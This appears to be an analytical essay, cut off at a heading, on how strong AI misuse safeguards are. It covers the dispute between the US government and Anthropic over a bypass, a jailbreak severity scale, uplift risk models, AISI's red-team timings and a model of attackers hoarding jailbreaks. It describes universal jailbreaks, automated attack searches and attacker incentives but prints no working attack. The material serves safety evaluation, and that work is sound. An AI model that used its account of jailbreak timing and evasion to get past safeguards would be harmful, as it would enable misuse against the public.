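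The new classifier may not have removed much danger. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, which, according to Anthropic, could find the same flaws and write the same demonstration. Unless that model's safeguards intervene, the user may get much the same answer. If Anthropic was right about the bypass, the repair mainly satisfied the government and caused false alarms for programmers. The repair was necessary if officials were right, but the 99% figure does not show that users can't reach the same abilities in other ways.

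Anthropic also reported that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing centre, had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, so if the report is accurate, the department's own testers thought highly of the safeguards whose bypass had led to its order. But this is Anthropic's summary of their view, published while it was relaunching the product. Some commentators have since gone beyond what Anthropic claimed. For example, the security newsletter Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* states that CAISI verified the 99% figure.

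Anthropic also made commitments to the government. Before it broadly releases a model that materially advances capabilities relevant to national security, it will give officials early access to the model and its safeguards, and its technical staff will help them test. It will notify officials of significant jailbreaks and share its fixes for independent testing. It also promised computing power and dedicated teams for joint research, and said it would work towards a voluntary industry-wide standard. Early access to the safeguards may be the most useful of these commitments, because officials could then assess a safeguard themselves before a phone call from a competitor forces them to.

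### A scale for rating jailbreaks

Anthropic blamed part of the trouble on the lack of any agreed way to say how bad a jailbreak is. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners it began drafting one, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale. Assessors score a jailbreak on four axes:

- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools. The top score of 4 is for output at the level of an expert, or output that greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if someone misuses it.
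- **Breadth:** how many different targets or kinds of attack the technique works on. A technique that works on a single flaw scores 0.
- **Ease of weaponisation:** how little effort and skill with AI models an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker can learn the technique. A public one gets the full score, and one that a trusted researcher keeps confidential gets 0.

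The sum of the scores gives a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is several times more serious than the one below. Assessors may raise the result, for example when no quick repair exists or when combining the jailbreak with another makes it worse, but they may not lower it. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes two of Anthropic's examples. A publicly shared prompt that disables safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is rated CJS-4, and help with an attack that appears in common tutorials is rated CJS-0.

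Capability gain matters most, because a jailbreak that scores zero on it is rated CJS-0 regardless of its other scores. In Anthropic's Log4Shell example, the rating falls from serious to zero once other tools can produce the same output. It would stay at zero even if the jailbreak were public and worked on the first attempt.

If Anthropic's account of Amazon's finding is right, the bypass would have a capability gain of zero and be rated CJS-0. If the bypass opened the model's full cyber abilities, it would score high on both capability gain and breadth. Outside testers could find out which is closer to the truth by trying the technique on harder software and giving weaker models the same tasks. The scale's main attraction is that it lets people measure what a bypass does instead of arguing about whether it counts as a jailbreak.

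Choosing the comparison tools still takes judgement, and the draft comes from companies with products at stake. Resilient Cyber argues that a scale owned by the companies it rates will struggle to be credible, and would prefer that an independent standards body run it. Its author acknowledges that he helped found a rival scoring project. He also notes that the four axes do not account for where a model is running. The same jailbreak does far more damage when the model controls a company's live systems than when it is a customer service chatbot. Software security had a similar problem with its severity scores, which do not show whether attackers are using a flaw, and the US government no longer bases its repair deadlines on them.

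### Who may withdraw credit, and on what evidence?

Lutnick's order showed that the US government can in practice, within a day, stop a company from relying on its safeguards to justify a release. Its legal power to do so is much less certain. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Lutnick cited a 2018 law allowing interim controls on emerging technologies and a regulation about military intelligence users in particular countries. Nobody had previously used that regulation to require a licence for every foreigner in the world. The Commerce Department had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using cloud software remotely was not an export. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

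The decision also followed little formal procedure. Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees export controls, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed it and were not required to (S&P Global, 2026). Anthropic said that by 12 June the government had given it only verbal evidence of the bypass. The company accepts that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants the process to be transparent, set out in statute and based on technical facts.

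Anthropic also has the better argument about what a single bypass proves. It said at launch that some jailbreaks would get through, so finding a narrow one did not contradict its case for release. According to press reports cited by Herrera and Nolan, officials insisted on safeguards that nobody could bypass, a standard that many security experts think no current model can meet. A sound reason to stop giving the safeguards credit would have been evidence of a universal jailbreak, or of a narrow one that produced an attack other tools could not.

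The government's position is easier to defend as a response to uncertainty. A major investor in Anthropic had warned officials despite having little to gain from doing so, and they had only the company's assurance that the finding was minor. A brief suspension while independent testers checked the finding would have been reasonable. But the suspension lasted 18 days for Fable 5 and initially cut off Glasswing's defenders too. The government did not publish test results to justify either imposing or lifting it.

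An administration official told Axios that any model at the level of Mythos or above would now have to go through the administration, while weaker models did not count as national security threats. That amounts to a capability threshold, but developers do not know exactly where it is. In Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), lawmakers asked what the order meant for the wider industry. On 26 June another developer agreed, at the government's request, to release its new models first to a small group of partners. Mayer Brown suggests the department could publish the technical characteristics of the models that concern it. Developers would then know which models need approval, but not how strong the safeguards must be to get it.

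## How is a safeguard's strength turned into a risk estimate?

Suppose testers report that a skilled person needs 40 hours to get past a model's safeguards. Whether 40 hours is enough depends on how many people might try, how long they would persist, and how much the model would help them once they got through. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) wants developers to set required levels of safeguard strength in advance. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* explains that they can do so only if they know how a test result relates to risk.

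Clymer and colleagues, some of whom work at AISI, propose a calculation that starts with the extra time an attacker needs to get past the safeguards and ends with the expected harm per year.

### Measuring the time that safeguards cost

Specialists first write a set of dangerous requests covering the steps an attacker would need help with. Testers then try to get answers from the guarded model, and a grader scores each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the unguarded model's answer). Each tester's results are plotted as a curve of requests fulfilled against time spent evading safeguards. A slow, steady climb means that each new answer takes fresh effort, but if the curve stays flat for days and then rises sharply, the tester has probably found a universal jailbreak.

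Clymer and colleagues design the test to overestimate attackers where possible. Testers can begin with the easiest requests, while a real attacker needs particular answers at particular times. Testers also get at least as much information about the safeguards as an attacker would have. They are contractors who earn a bonus for breaking the safeguards, and the developer drops those who do much worse than their peers. Testers should not own shares in the company, because shareholders gain if the model passes.

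The developer tests account bans separately because testers would spend less time looking for jailbreaks if it kept closing their accounts. In the main test, it leaves the accounts open, tells testers when it would have banned them, and adds a time penalty for each ban. A second team determines the size of the penalty by trying to get past the identity checks, and experts adjust it for illegal methods that the team cannot use. Suppose a tester spends 20 hours getting ten answers and would have lost two accounts. If replacing each account takes 15 hours, the curve shows 50 hours for those ten answers.

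The developer then combines the testers' curves and extrapolates the result beyond the period the curves cover. This is difficult, so the paper recommends continuous testing.

### From lost time to expected harm

The uplift model compares three situations: no AI assistant (none), an assistant without safeguards (pre), and the same assistant with safeguards (post). The uplift U of the guarded assistant is the risk with it minus the risk without any assistant:

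U = R(post) − R(none)

Each risk R is the expected damage per year:

R = a · D · ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts per year and D is the average damage from a successful one. The curve p(t) gives the chance that an attempt succeeds after an amount of effort t, and f(t) describes how much effort people put in before they stop. The integral averages the chance of success over everyone who tries, from those who give up early to those who persist. Only p(t) differs between the three situations. (The paper's equation for R(none) prints the curve for the unguarded assistant. This is evidently a slip, since the paper defines a separate curve for the case with no assistant.)

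Experts estimate the curve without an assistant, and use tests of raw capability to estimate the one for the unguarded assistant. The model derives the guarded curve from the unguarded one by adding the time lost to safeguards:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

Q is the number of dangerous requests an attacker makes per month with the unguarded assistant, so r requests take r/Q months. E(r) is the extra time needed to get those r requests past the safeguards, and it comes from the testers' curves. An attacker facing safeguards can reach the same chance of success, but needs longer to do so. For example, if someone could get 30 answers in one month from the unguarded assistant and the safeguards add two months, their chance of success after three months is what it would have been after one month without safeguards. An attacker willing to spend only two months never reaches that chance of success.

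### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. Each year 20 people attempt an attack. Half stop after one month and the other half after six. Each month of effort raises an attacker's chance of success by 0.2 percentage points without the model and by 1 percentage point with the unguarded model.

Without the model, people in the first group have a 0.2% chance of success and those in the second have a 1.2% chance. The average is 0.7%, so 20 attempts a year produce 0.14 expected successes, or about one success every seven years. The model without safeguards raises expected successes to 0.70 a year. Safeguards that triple the time needed reduce that to 0.23, because one month of effort then achieves what a third of a month did before, and six months achieve what two did.

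Later, someone finds a universal jailbreak. Each attacker spends one week (0.25 month) on it once, and it then works on every request without making the answers worse.

| Situation | Useful months in a 1-month attempt | Useful months in a 6-month attempt | Expected successes a year | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 1 | 6 | 0.14 | 0 |
| Unguarded model | 1 | 6 | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| Guarded model | 0.33 | 2 | 0.23 | 0.09 |
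| Guarded model with universal jailbreak | 0.75 | 5.75 | 0.65 | 0.51 |

The safeguards remove about 83% of the uplift, and the jailbreak restores it to about 91% of its original size. A week is a quarter of the short attempt but only 4% of the long one, so a one-off delay hardly affects the most persistent attackers. The time to the first break is therefore a poor measure of protection unless the developer also knows how long each later answer takes to get. Davies reports in *State of Jailbreaks* that the time needed to jailbreak some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. That is a large improvement, but a one-off delay of 7 hours is small for someone with months to spend.

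The 83% depends on how well attackers would do without the model, but not on the number of attempts or the damage per success, which cancel out. If each month of unaided effort added 0.1 points instead of 0.2, the safeguards would remove only 74% of the uplift. At 0.3 points, they would remove 95%.

The formula can also estimate less risk from a guarded model than from no model at all, which is absurd because attackers could avoid any delay by ignoring the model. If the safeguards made everything take ten times as long, for example, expected successes would fall to 0.07, half the number without any model. This happens because the formula treats attackers' requests as fixed, however long the answers take. A developer should therefore never let the estimate for a guarded model fall below the one for no model.

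### What happens if the safeguards suddenly fail?

The hypothetical developer in Clymer and colleagues' paper commits to releasing the model only if the estimated risk is below a threshold. It will keep testing the safeguards while the model is on sale, and if tests predict that the risk will exceed the threshold, it will correct the problem within one month. The correction can be a repair or, in an extreme case, restricted access.

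A simulation of a sudden failure tests whether a month is fast enough. Attackers start at random times, and on a set date a universal jailbreak makes the safeguards useless. Anyone partway through an attempt keeps their progress and continues as if the model were unguarded. Because attempts take time to succeed, risk rises over several months before leveling off. In the published run, risk took three months to pass the threshold, which left the developer two months to spare.

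The three months come from example settings, so they are not a finding about any real model. A threshold closer to the starting risk would leave less time. The simulation also keeps the number of attempts constant, although news of a working jailbreak might lead more people to try. The month has to include the time needed to notice the failure as well as correct it.

In the invented example, even one month at the jailbroken level would add about 0.035 expected successes, more than a third of the uplift the guarded model otherwise provides in a year. The paper calls its one-month limit arbitrary and says it would be too slow if a jailbreak let someone cause large-scale harm within days. The paper leaves such fast harms as an open problem.

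### When can failure rates be multiplied?

In the main test, the testers attack refusal training and classifiers together, so their curves already show the combined effect. A developer that has tested each layer separately may be tempted to multiply the failure rates. The exact rule for two layers is:

P(both fail) = P(first fails) × P(second fails, given that the first failed)

The developer can multiply two layers' failure rates only if their misses are independent. Suppose an input classifier and an output classifier each miss 5% of harmful requests. If their misses are independent, 0.25% of harmful requests get past both. But if the requests that get past the input classifier are the best disguised ones, the output classifier might miss 60% of them. Then 3% would get past both, twelve times as many.

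Safeguard layers are unlikely to fail independently when an attacker chooses the requests. Attackers discard attempts that any layer blocks and build on those that pass every layer. Two classifiers may also miss the same attacks if the same company trained them on similar examples. A developer can avoid assuming independence by testing the whole system, or by measuring each layer on requests that passed the earlier layers.

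The same caution applies to arguments that several unlikely events would have to coincide. In 2025 Anthropic considered whether someone building a weapon could buy a secret universal jailbreak on the black market. The seller would have to find it well before bounty hunters did and sell it only to people who would not report it. The attacker would have to be one of those few buyers and accept an added risk of detection. Anthropic reasonably judged this combination unlikely, but multiplying small probabilities for each event would give too low a figure, because a seller who vets buyers carefully makes several of the events more likely at once.

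### Anthropic's argument without a risk figure

Anthropic's 2025 case for its safeguards used many of the same elements but did not calculate a risk. Anthropic examined seven ways an attacker could get sustained help with a weapon, and treated a publicly known, highly effective universal jailbreak as the most important. It considered the other six unlikely: finding such a jailbreak alone, getting a secret one from someone else, exploiting a trusted user's exemption, stealing the model's weights, using a version made from weights someone else stole, and piecing together help from questions that looked harmless.

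For the main threat, Anthropic expected highly effective public jailbreaks to be available on at most one day in every five to ten. This forecast was a judgement based on how hard such jailbreaks were to find and how quickly staff could fix them. In the invented example, suppose attackers work as fast as they would without safeguards on days when a jailbreak is available, and at a third of that speed on other days. The safeguards then remove 67% of the uplift if a jailbreak is available one day in five, and 75% if it is one day in ten. Attackers who saved their questions for days with a jailbreak would get more uplift than these figures imply.

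#### Tests of the classifiers

The evidence that such jailbreaks were hard to find came partly from a public challenge in which people tried to get a model to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 who succeeded on the first question, four succeeded on all eight, each after an estimated 33 hours or more. In an earlier study, none of the 405 invited testers found a universal jailbreak that got the model to answer most of the questions in about as much detail as an unguarded model would.

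Both results came from earlier classifiers. Anthropic planned to deploy smaller ones that had to block fewer harmless requests, and it acknowledged that these might be easier to beat. Clymer and colleagues' safety case requires the tested safeguards to be no stronger than the deployed ones, so the challenge alone would not have satisfied it.

Automated tests of the near-final system filled part of this gap. Anthropic applied known jailbreak techniques to 25 harmful biology questions, and the system blocked 99.7% of the roughly 10,000 resulting examples. It also blocked 98.3% of a set of successful attacks from an earlier bug bounty (a programme that pays people who report flaws), compared with 93.1% for the older system that had withstood thousands of hours of testing. On two public sets of biology questions the new system blocked only 64.6% and 72.3%, but those sets leave out the most dangerous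 questions, and Anthropic did not expect to block everything in them. The system did well against known attacks, but a person who invents a new one may get past it much more often.

#### The quality of jailbroken answers

Anthropic also argued that jailbreaks often make the answers worse. In the public challenge, graders counted the relevant details in each answer. The jailbroken answers scored lower than the unguarded model's on seven of the eight questions, averaging 6.0 points against 9.6 on one of them. On the remaining question they scored slightly higher, 4.8 against 4.4. Participants moved on as soon as an answer passed, so they might have got better answers if they had kept trying.

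A small trial tested more directly whether a jailbreak would help a novice. Anthropic recruited 24 people with scientific or technical backgrounds but no experience in biology, and gave them up to 16 hours to write a detailed plan for acquiring an infectious virus. One group of eight had only internet search, another had an unguarded model, and the third had a guarded model with a tool that applied an expert's jailbreak for them. Biosecurity specialists graded the plans.

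The group with the unguarded model did significantly better than the other two. The group with the jailbreak did about as well as the group with only internet search, even though it had an extra day because of early technical problems. Anthropic concluded that this jailbreak made the model much less helpful, but warned against assuming that all jailbreaks do.

With eight people in each group, the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Participants also had only days to write a plan, while a real attacker might have months to notice mistakes and ask again. Still, the result suggests that the quality of jailbroken answers matters, which the uplift model leaves out by treating safeguards purely as a delay. The jailbreak in the invented example was so damaging because it kept the answers at full quality. If jailbroken answers gave only half the model's usual benefit for each month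 of work, the uplift would return to about 45% of its original size instead of 91%. A developer therefore needs to know how useful the answers are after a jailbreak as well as how long the jailbreak took.

#### The 2026 reassessment

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) rated the company's contribution to catastrophic risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible". It drew partly on a trial in which participants with access to Claude Opus 4 without safeguards wrote plans that scored 63% on average, compared with 25% for the control group. The ratio of 2.53 was below the threshold of 2.8 for stronger protection, and every participant's plan still contained critical failures. Anthropic said it was hard to infer from such results how much the model would help someone over months of real work.

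Two of the conditions behind the 2025 argument had changed by then. In 2025, Anthropic had listed reviews of past records among its ways of learning about jailbreaks that beat the other layers. It had since put less emphasis on these reviews because it had not found the results actionable enough. It had also agreed to let one life sciences company use up to 10,000 exemptions from the classifiers, though its staff vetted users for these. A numerical model would at least have required Anthropic to estimate how much each change affected the risk, which a verbal rating does not show.

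### How reliable is the estimate?

Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain inputs, but think an uncertain model is generally more useful than none. Anthropic preferred not to put a number on the risk. The two positions are easier to reconcile if the model is used to compare safeguards, because it can show which of two removes more uplift even if nobody knows how many people attempt an attack each year. But a release decision based on a fixed limit for expected harm requires that number, which experts have to guess.

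The risk model covers only novices, whom the paper defines as people with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. The safety case has to show that the assistant adds no significant risk through anyone else. This may be plausible for an AI model that only explains laboratory work to beginners, but it is much less plausible for one that can speed up expert hackers. Experts would need their own curves because, although they may make fewer attempts, each attempt is more likely to succeed, and they can do more with an incomplete answer.

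Novices can also copy jailbreaks from people with far more skill. In the paper, testers can therefore search the internet for jailbreaks and buy them after the model is released. An estimate made before release cannot include a jailbreak that nobody has found yet.

The assumption that an assistant affects risk only by saving time is also doubtful. *An Example Safety Case* treats the number of attempts and the damage from each success as fixed. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) presents nine tentative models of AI-assisted cyberattacks, seven of which show that the AI systems of the time increased risk. The estimated increase came from more attackers, more attempts, a higher chance of success and greater damage, and no single factor dominated. A safeguard that only slows each attacker might therefore leave some of that risk.

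The assumption that harm is slow is also weaker for cyberattacks, which may take much less than two weeks of work, the minimum that counts as an attempt in the model. Anthropic publishes no comparable rating for cyberattacks. Its August 2026 risk report has no chapter on offensive hacking because the company's policy does not list it among the four main threats (ai.rud.is, 2026).

Guessed inputs can change a risk estimate by a factor of ten. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) estimates that a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, released with safety filters, would cause $7.9 billion, $39.3 billion or $78.7 billion in extra cyber harm, depending on the baseline assumption. All three estimates exceed the $1 billion benchmark that the paper uses, so the verdict is the same for each. With a limit of $20 billion, the choice of baseline would have changed the verdict, because the lowest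 estimate would have fallen under the limit and the other two would have exceeded it.

A developer can choose pessimistic inputs to be safe, but their effects multiply. Doubling the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage makes the risk estimate eight times as high. Clymer and colleagues warn that overly cautious evaluations could "cry wolf" and burden companies unnecessarily.

A risk estimate for a guarded model does not apply when the safeguards are not running, even if its inputs are good. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's biological weapons classifiers did not run on contractors' chats from May 2025 until April 2026. Contractors are a much smaller group than the public, but no estimate for the guarded model applied to those chats.

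### Reporting results with and without safeguards

Outsiders can check a developer's estimate only if they know how the model performs both with and without safeguards. Suppose two models have the same residual risk, 0.23 expected successes a year with safeguards in place. Without safeguards, the first would lead to 0.25 and the second to 0.70, so a universal jailbreak or a theft of the weights would be far more serious for the second.

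Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* that developers should disclose test results from both before and after safeguards are added. If a model lacks dangerous capabilities but readily answers dangerous requests, it may be safe to release, but the developer has to improve its safeguards before building a more capable one. If a model has dangerous capabilities but reliably refuses such requests, the developer may be able to sell access while keeping the weights secure. Either set of results alone would not distinguish these cases from safer or more dangerous ones.

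The paper's review of company reports in early 2025 found that few included test results both with and without safeguards. OpenAI reported both for its o1 model. Anthropic reported results for versions of Claude with reduced refusals, and Google only for the guarded Gemini 1.5. Meta published a single sentence saying it had found no meaningful uplift from Llama 3.1 in weapons-related tests. Independent evaluators had mostly tested guarded models, possibly because companies gave them access to nothing else.

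The paper also tests the approach on four models. Unguarded versions weren't available, so it estimates dangerous knowledge using about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions mild enough for guarded models to answer. It then tests the safeguards with 39 requests that were more openly dangerous. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both answered 70 to 75% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, but o1 complied with only 10 to 15% of the dangerous requests, while GPT-4o complied with half. A test of knowledge alone would have made the two models look equally risky.

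How risky the models look also depends on where one sets the limits. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) uses limits of 60% for accuracy and 20% for compliance, which it calls arbitrary. At an accuracy limit of 80%, none of the four models would have counted as dangerously capable. Compliance rates do not show how long a determined attacker would need to get around the safeguards, so the paper recommends that companies separately report how well their safeguards withstand such attempts.

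One objection is that a developer needs only one sound argument for release. If a model cannot give dangerous help, its refusal rate does not affect the decision. Bowen and colleagues reply that the result would still show whether the safeguards are ready for a more capable successor. This is a good reason to collect the data, though it does not make the present release safer. Another objection is that an unguarded version made for testing would be worth stealing. Bowen and colleagues think restricted access can manage that risk. Where publishing the full results would be dangerous, they propose that companies state publicly only whether a model crossed a threshold, and give the details to government institutes.

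Anthropic's small virus-planning trial is a useful example for such reports because it compared people with no AI model, people with an unguarded model, and people with a guarded model and a known jailbreak. A larger, longer trial with several jailbreaks could replace some of the expert guesses in the uplift model with measurements.

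## How long do safeguards hold against skilled testers?

Much of the public evidence on how long safeguards hold comes from AISI. Its testers measure how long an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak that gets answers nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards. By December 2025, they had found universal jailbreaks in every system they had tested, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

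The effort needed to break safeguards varied widely. AISI compared two leading models, released six months apart between 2024 and 2025, on requests for help with biological misuse. An expert got past the first model's safeguards in 10 minutes using a publicly known weakness. Getting past the second model's safeguards took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new jailbreak. The two jailbreaks worked about equally well.

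The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes this as a 40-fold improvement "between model generations". Two data points are weak evidence for that. AISI did not name the models, and developers' safeguards differ so much that the choice of models could account for part of the gap. Davies, who works on these tests at AISI, said that some of the latest models took his team about 30 minutes to break and others about five hours. The comparison shows how well a system could be defended by 2025, but not how fast the industry as a whole was improving.

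### Why some requests are better protected

A model's safeguards can be much stronger against some kinds of requests than others. Davies described a model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Developers have built extra classifiers and training specifically for biology, and these may not prevent misuse in other subjects. AISI adds that a subject with few harmless uses may be easier to defend, because the developer can block more requests without disrupting ordinary customers. Protection was uneven even within a subject, and some models answered certain malicious requests without any jailbreak.

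More capable models do not necessarily have stronger safeguards. AISI and Gray Swan AI, a security company, ran a public competition in which people attacked a range of models. AISI then compared each model's resistance to a selection of these attacks with its score on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions. More capable models did slightly better on average, but differences in GPQA score accounted for just under 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). Davies called GPQA a flawed measure of capability.

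AISI concludes that robustness depends mostly on how much effort a developer puts into its defences. A more capable model can be easier to attack if the system monitoring it is too weak to interpret the conversation. A developer therefore cannot assume that a more capable model will be harder to jailbreak than its predecessor, and has to test it with its own safeguards.

### Newer models in 2026

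In February 2026, AISI announced an automated attack that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. AISI's later results on OpenAI's models mostly concern cybersecurity. The Decoder reports that AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had flagged, including multi-step tasks in which the model acted as an agent. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but AISI could not verify how well the final version worked.

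AISI tested the next model, GPT-5.6, over several rounds, and OpenAI made repairs between them. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round, often within hours. These jailbreaks appeared to leave the model's hacking ability intact. OpenAI had worked to fix the specific jailbreaks by the July release, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

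OpenAI also searched for universal jailbreaks automatically, using computing power equivalent to more than 700,000 hours on an A100, a common AI chip. It tested the best one on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking switched off, the jailbroken model completed 83.0% of the tasks, compared with 83.6% for the model without the jailbreak. The jailbreak therefore barely reduced the model's performance, unlike the one in Anthropic's small virus-planning trial. With the safeguards running, the attack initially succeeded on 10.0% of tasks. It succeeded on none after further repairs, but this result covers only one attack that OpenAI already knew about.

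Four private testing firms worked on GPT-5.6 for more than a month, and OpenAI says that before launch it fixed everything they found. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) reports that a search using publicly documented methods found a universal jailbreak for about $58 on Grok 4.5 and $278 on Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol at a cost of more than $14,200. AISI had broken the GPT-5.6 safeguards before release, with more expertise and far more information about them, so resisting known methods is much easier than resisting a skilled team.

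OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, was significantly more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol. But progress has not been steady. In tests without classifiers, the average safety score on the most severe biology requests fell from 0.958 for GPT-5.5 to 0.943 for GPT-5.6 Sol, then rose to 0.998 for Astra, according to OpenAI. In November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a lighter model, GPT-6.2 Sol. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that both resisted jailbreaks less well than GPT-6 Astra in early tests, and that OpenAI responded by adjusting what the models refuse.

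Outside testers found one such weakness before the release. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early version, with its classifiers switched off, that rarely refused requests on one biology test. SecureBio reported this to OpenAI, and the updated version refused every request on that test. Versions with the full production safeguards had refused throughout, so the other layers had compensated for the weakness. Only a separate test of the model's own refusals showed how heavily the product depended on its classifiers.

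### Anthropic's volunteers and bounty hunters

Anthropic has invited many people to attack its filters, called Constitutional Classifiers. In the early tests, none of the 405 invited testers found a universal jailbreak that met Anthropic's criteria. Only four people passed every question in the 2025 public challenge. Davies' team at AISI also tested the classifiers, found several attacks and helped Anthropic fix the weaknesses they exploited.

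Outside testers searched for more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5, which is encouraging but less conclusive than it sounds. If a universal jailbreak took 300 hours to find on average, and every tester's hour were equally productive, a 1,000-hour search would still fail about 4% of the time. In practice, some testers' hours are far more productive than others'. AISI's progress against Fable 5 in one brief round suggests that a few specialists may be more effective than a large group. A developer that reports only total hours leaves out the testers' skill.

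### What expert hours leave out

Most attackers are less skilled than AISI's testers, and AISI expects a novice would need far longer than seven hours to develop a similar jailbreak. The hours recorded for a single model also don't include the years AISI's testers have spent learning how safeguards fail, or the knowledge that the firms OpenAI hires bring from earlier launches. Testers' growing skill also complicates comparisons over time. Davies said his team's attacks became more sophisticated whenever defenders made progress, so a model that took seven hours to jailbreak in 2025 may have been better defended than one that would have taken seven hours in 2024.

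Testers also get help that attackers don't. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI showed AISI the exact wording of its policies, the reasoning of the system that judged each answer, and the classifiers' verdicts as they came in. An attacker would have to infer much of this from refusals. In an earlier collaboration on biological safeguards, OpenAI switched off some of its enforcement so that AISI could examine parts of the system separately. Testers can also fail hundreds of times and learn from each failure, while attackers face account bans and have to limit their failed attempts or keep replacing accounts.

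These differences mean that expert hours can greatly underestimate the effort an attacker would need to find a jailbreak alone. When a jailbreak is shared, expert hours can instead overestimate the effort per user. If an expert spends seven hours on a jailbreak and 1,000 people use it, that is about 25 seconds of work per user. However, wide sharing also makes the developer more likely to hear of the jailbreak and fix it, so the harm to the public depends on how quickly it spreads and how quickly the developer fixes it.

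Human hours are a less useful measure when attacks are automated, because a program can keep searching overnight without adding to an expert's working time. The cost of an automated attack depends on the price of computing power, the number of queries and how many accounts the developer bans. Developers should report these figures alongside any human effort. They also need to separate the cost of building the attack program from the cost of running it on another model, because the program may only need to be built once.

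Payment affects how long people keep trying to break safeguards. A bounty hunter may reasonably stop when the likely reward no longer justifies more work, but a criminal who expects to make millions from an intrusion has reason to continue. Someone who finds a jailbreak may earn more by selling or using it than by reporting it. An unclaimed bounty can therefore mean that the safeguards are strong, the reward is too small, or someone found a jailbreak and chose to sell or use it instead.

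Breaking a safeguard is different from causing harm. AISI cautions that its compliance measure does not show whether an answer is accurate or whether a novice could use it.

### Are attackers saving their best jailbreaks?

Developers can learn only from jailbreaks that someone reports or uses. *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* argues that some attackers may be saving strong ones for future models. Using a jailbreak makes it easier for the developer to find and fix, so an attacker who uses it on today's model may lose the chance to use it on a more capable one. If many attackers are waiting, current safeguards look stronger than they are.

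The essay presents this choice as a simple model. A jailbreak has a half-life of h months, which means that its chance of still working halves every h months. The capabilities of AI models double every τ months. Using the jailbreak today is worth 1 unit, and each doubling adds another unit to its value. The expected value of waiting Δ months is then:

U(Δ) = 2^(−Δ/h) · (1 + Δ/τ)

The first factor is the chance that the jailbreak still works, and the second is what it would then be worth. The best time to wait is:

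Δ* = h/ln 2 − τ

If this is negative, the attacker should use the jailbreak immediately. The essay estimates τ at roughly 4.3 months, based on METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI models can complete, so waiting is worthwhile only if the half-life is longer than about three months.

| Half-life of the jailbreak | Best time to wait | Expected value, if immediate use is worth 1 |
|---|---|---|
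| 3 months | Almost none | 1.00 |
| 6 months | 4.4 months | 1.22 |
| 12 months | 13.0 months | 1.90 |
| 24 months | 30.3 months | 3.35 |

The essay concludes that attackers might hold jailbreaks for months or years. But if jailbreaks have a half-life of six months, waiting adds only 22% to the expected value and leaves the attacker with about a 40% chance of getting nothing. Many criminals would take the money now. The incentive to wait becomes strong only if jailbreaks last a year or more, and nobody has published a good estimate of how long private ones last.

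The essay compares saved jailbreaks to secret software flaws, which have a median life of about five years by one estimate it cites. Jailbreaks of commercial models probably last much less time. A software flaw can remain on millions of machines until their owners install an update, but an AI developer runs its own model and can change the safeguards on any day. Between July and November 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, so a jailbreak saved in July would have had to survive two model changes in about four months. OpenAI also tests new models against jailbreaks from earlier rounds, though this directly covers only the ones it knows about. The setback with GPT-6.2 shows that a new model is not always harder to break, so some saved jailbreaks may well survive.

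The model also treats the choice as all or nothing, but a careful attacker could use a jailbreak rarely enough to avoid notice. The value of waiting could also rise faster than the model assumes. If a later AI model can break into systems that today's cannot, an attacker may have good reason to wait even if the half-life is short.

Withholding jailbreaks matters most for evidence from bounties and from the absence of known attacks, because people who find a jailbreak can gain by keeping it secret. It matters less for AISI's results, because AISI's testers look for weaknesses to report to the developer and have no reason to save a jailbreak for a better model.

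The essay also makes a simpler point that seems stronger. Some people who could build excellent jailbreaks may not have tried yet, because existing models are too weak to be useful to them. They may start trying when a more capable model comes out, and the safeguards will then face better attackers, even if nobody was hoarding jailbreaks. A developer should therefore not assume that an unchanged safeguard will hold as well on a much more capable model.

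### Does it matter that every safeguard can be broken?

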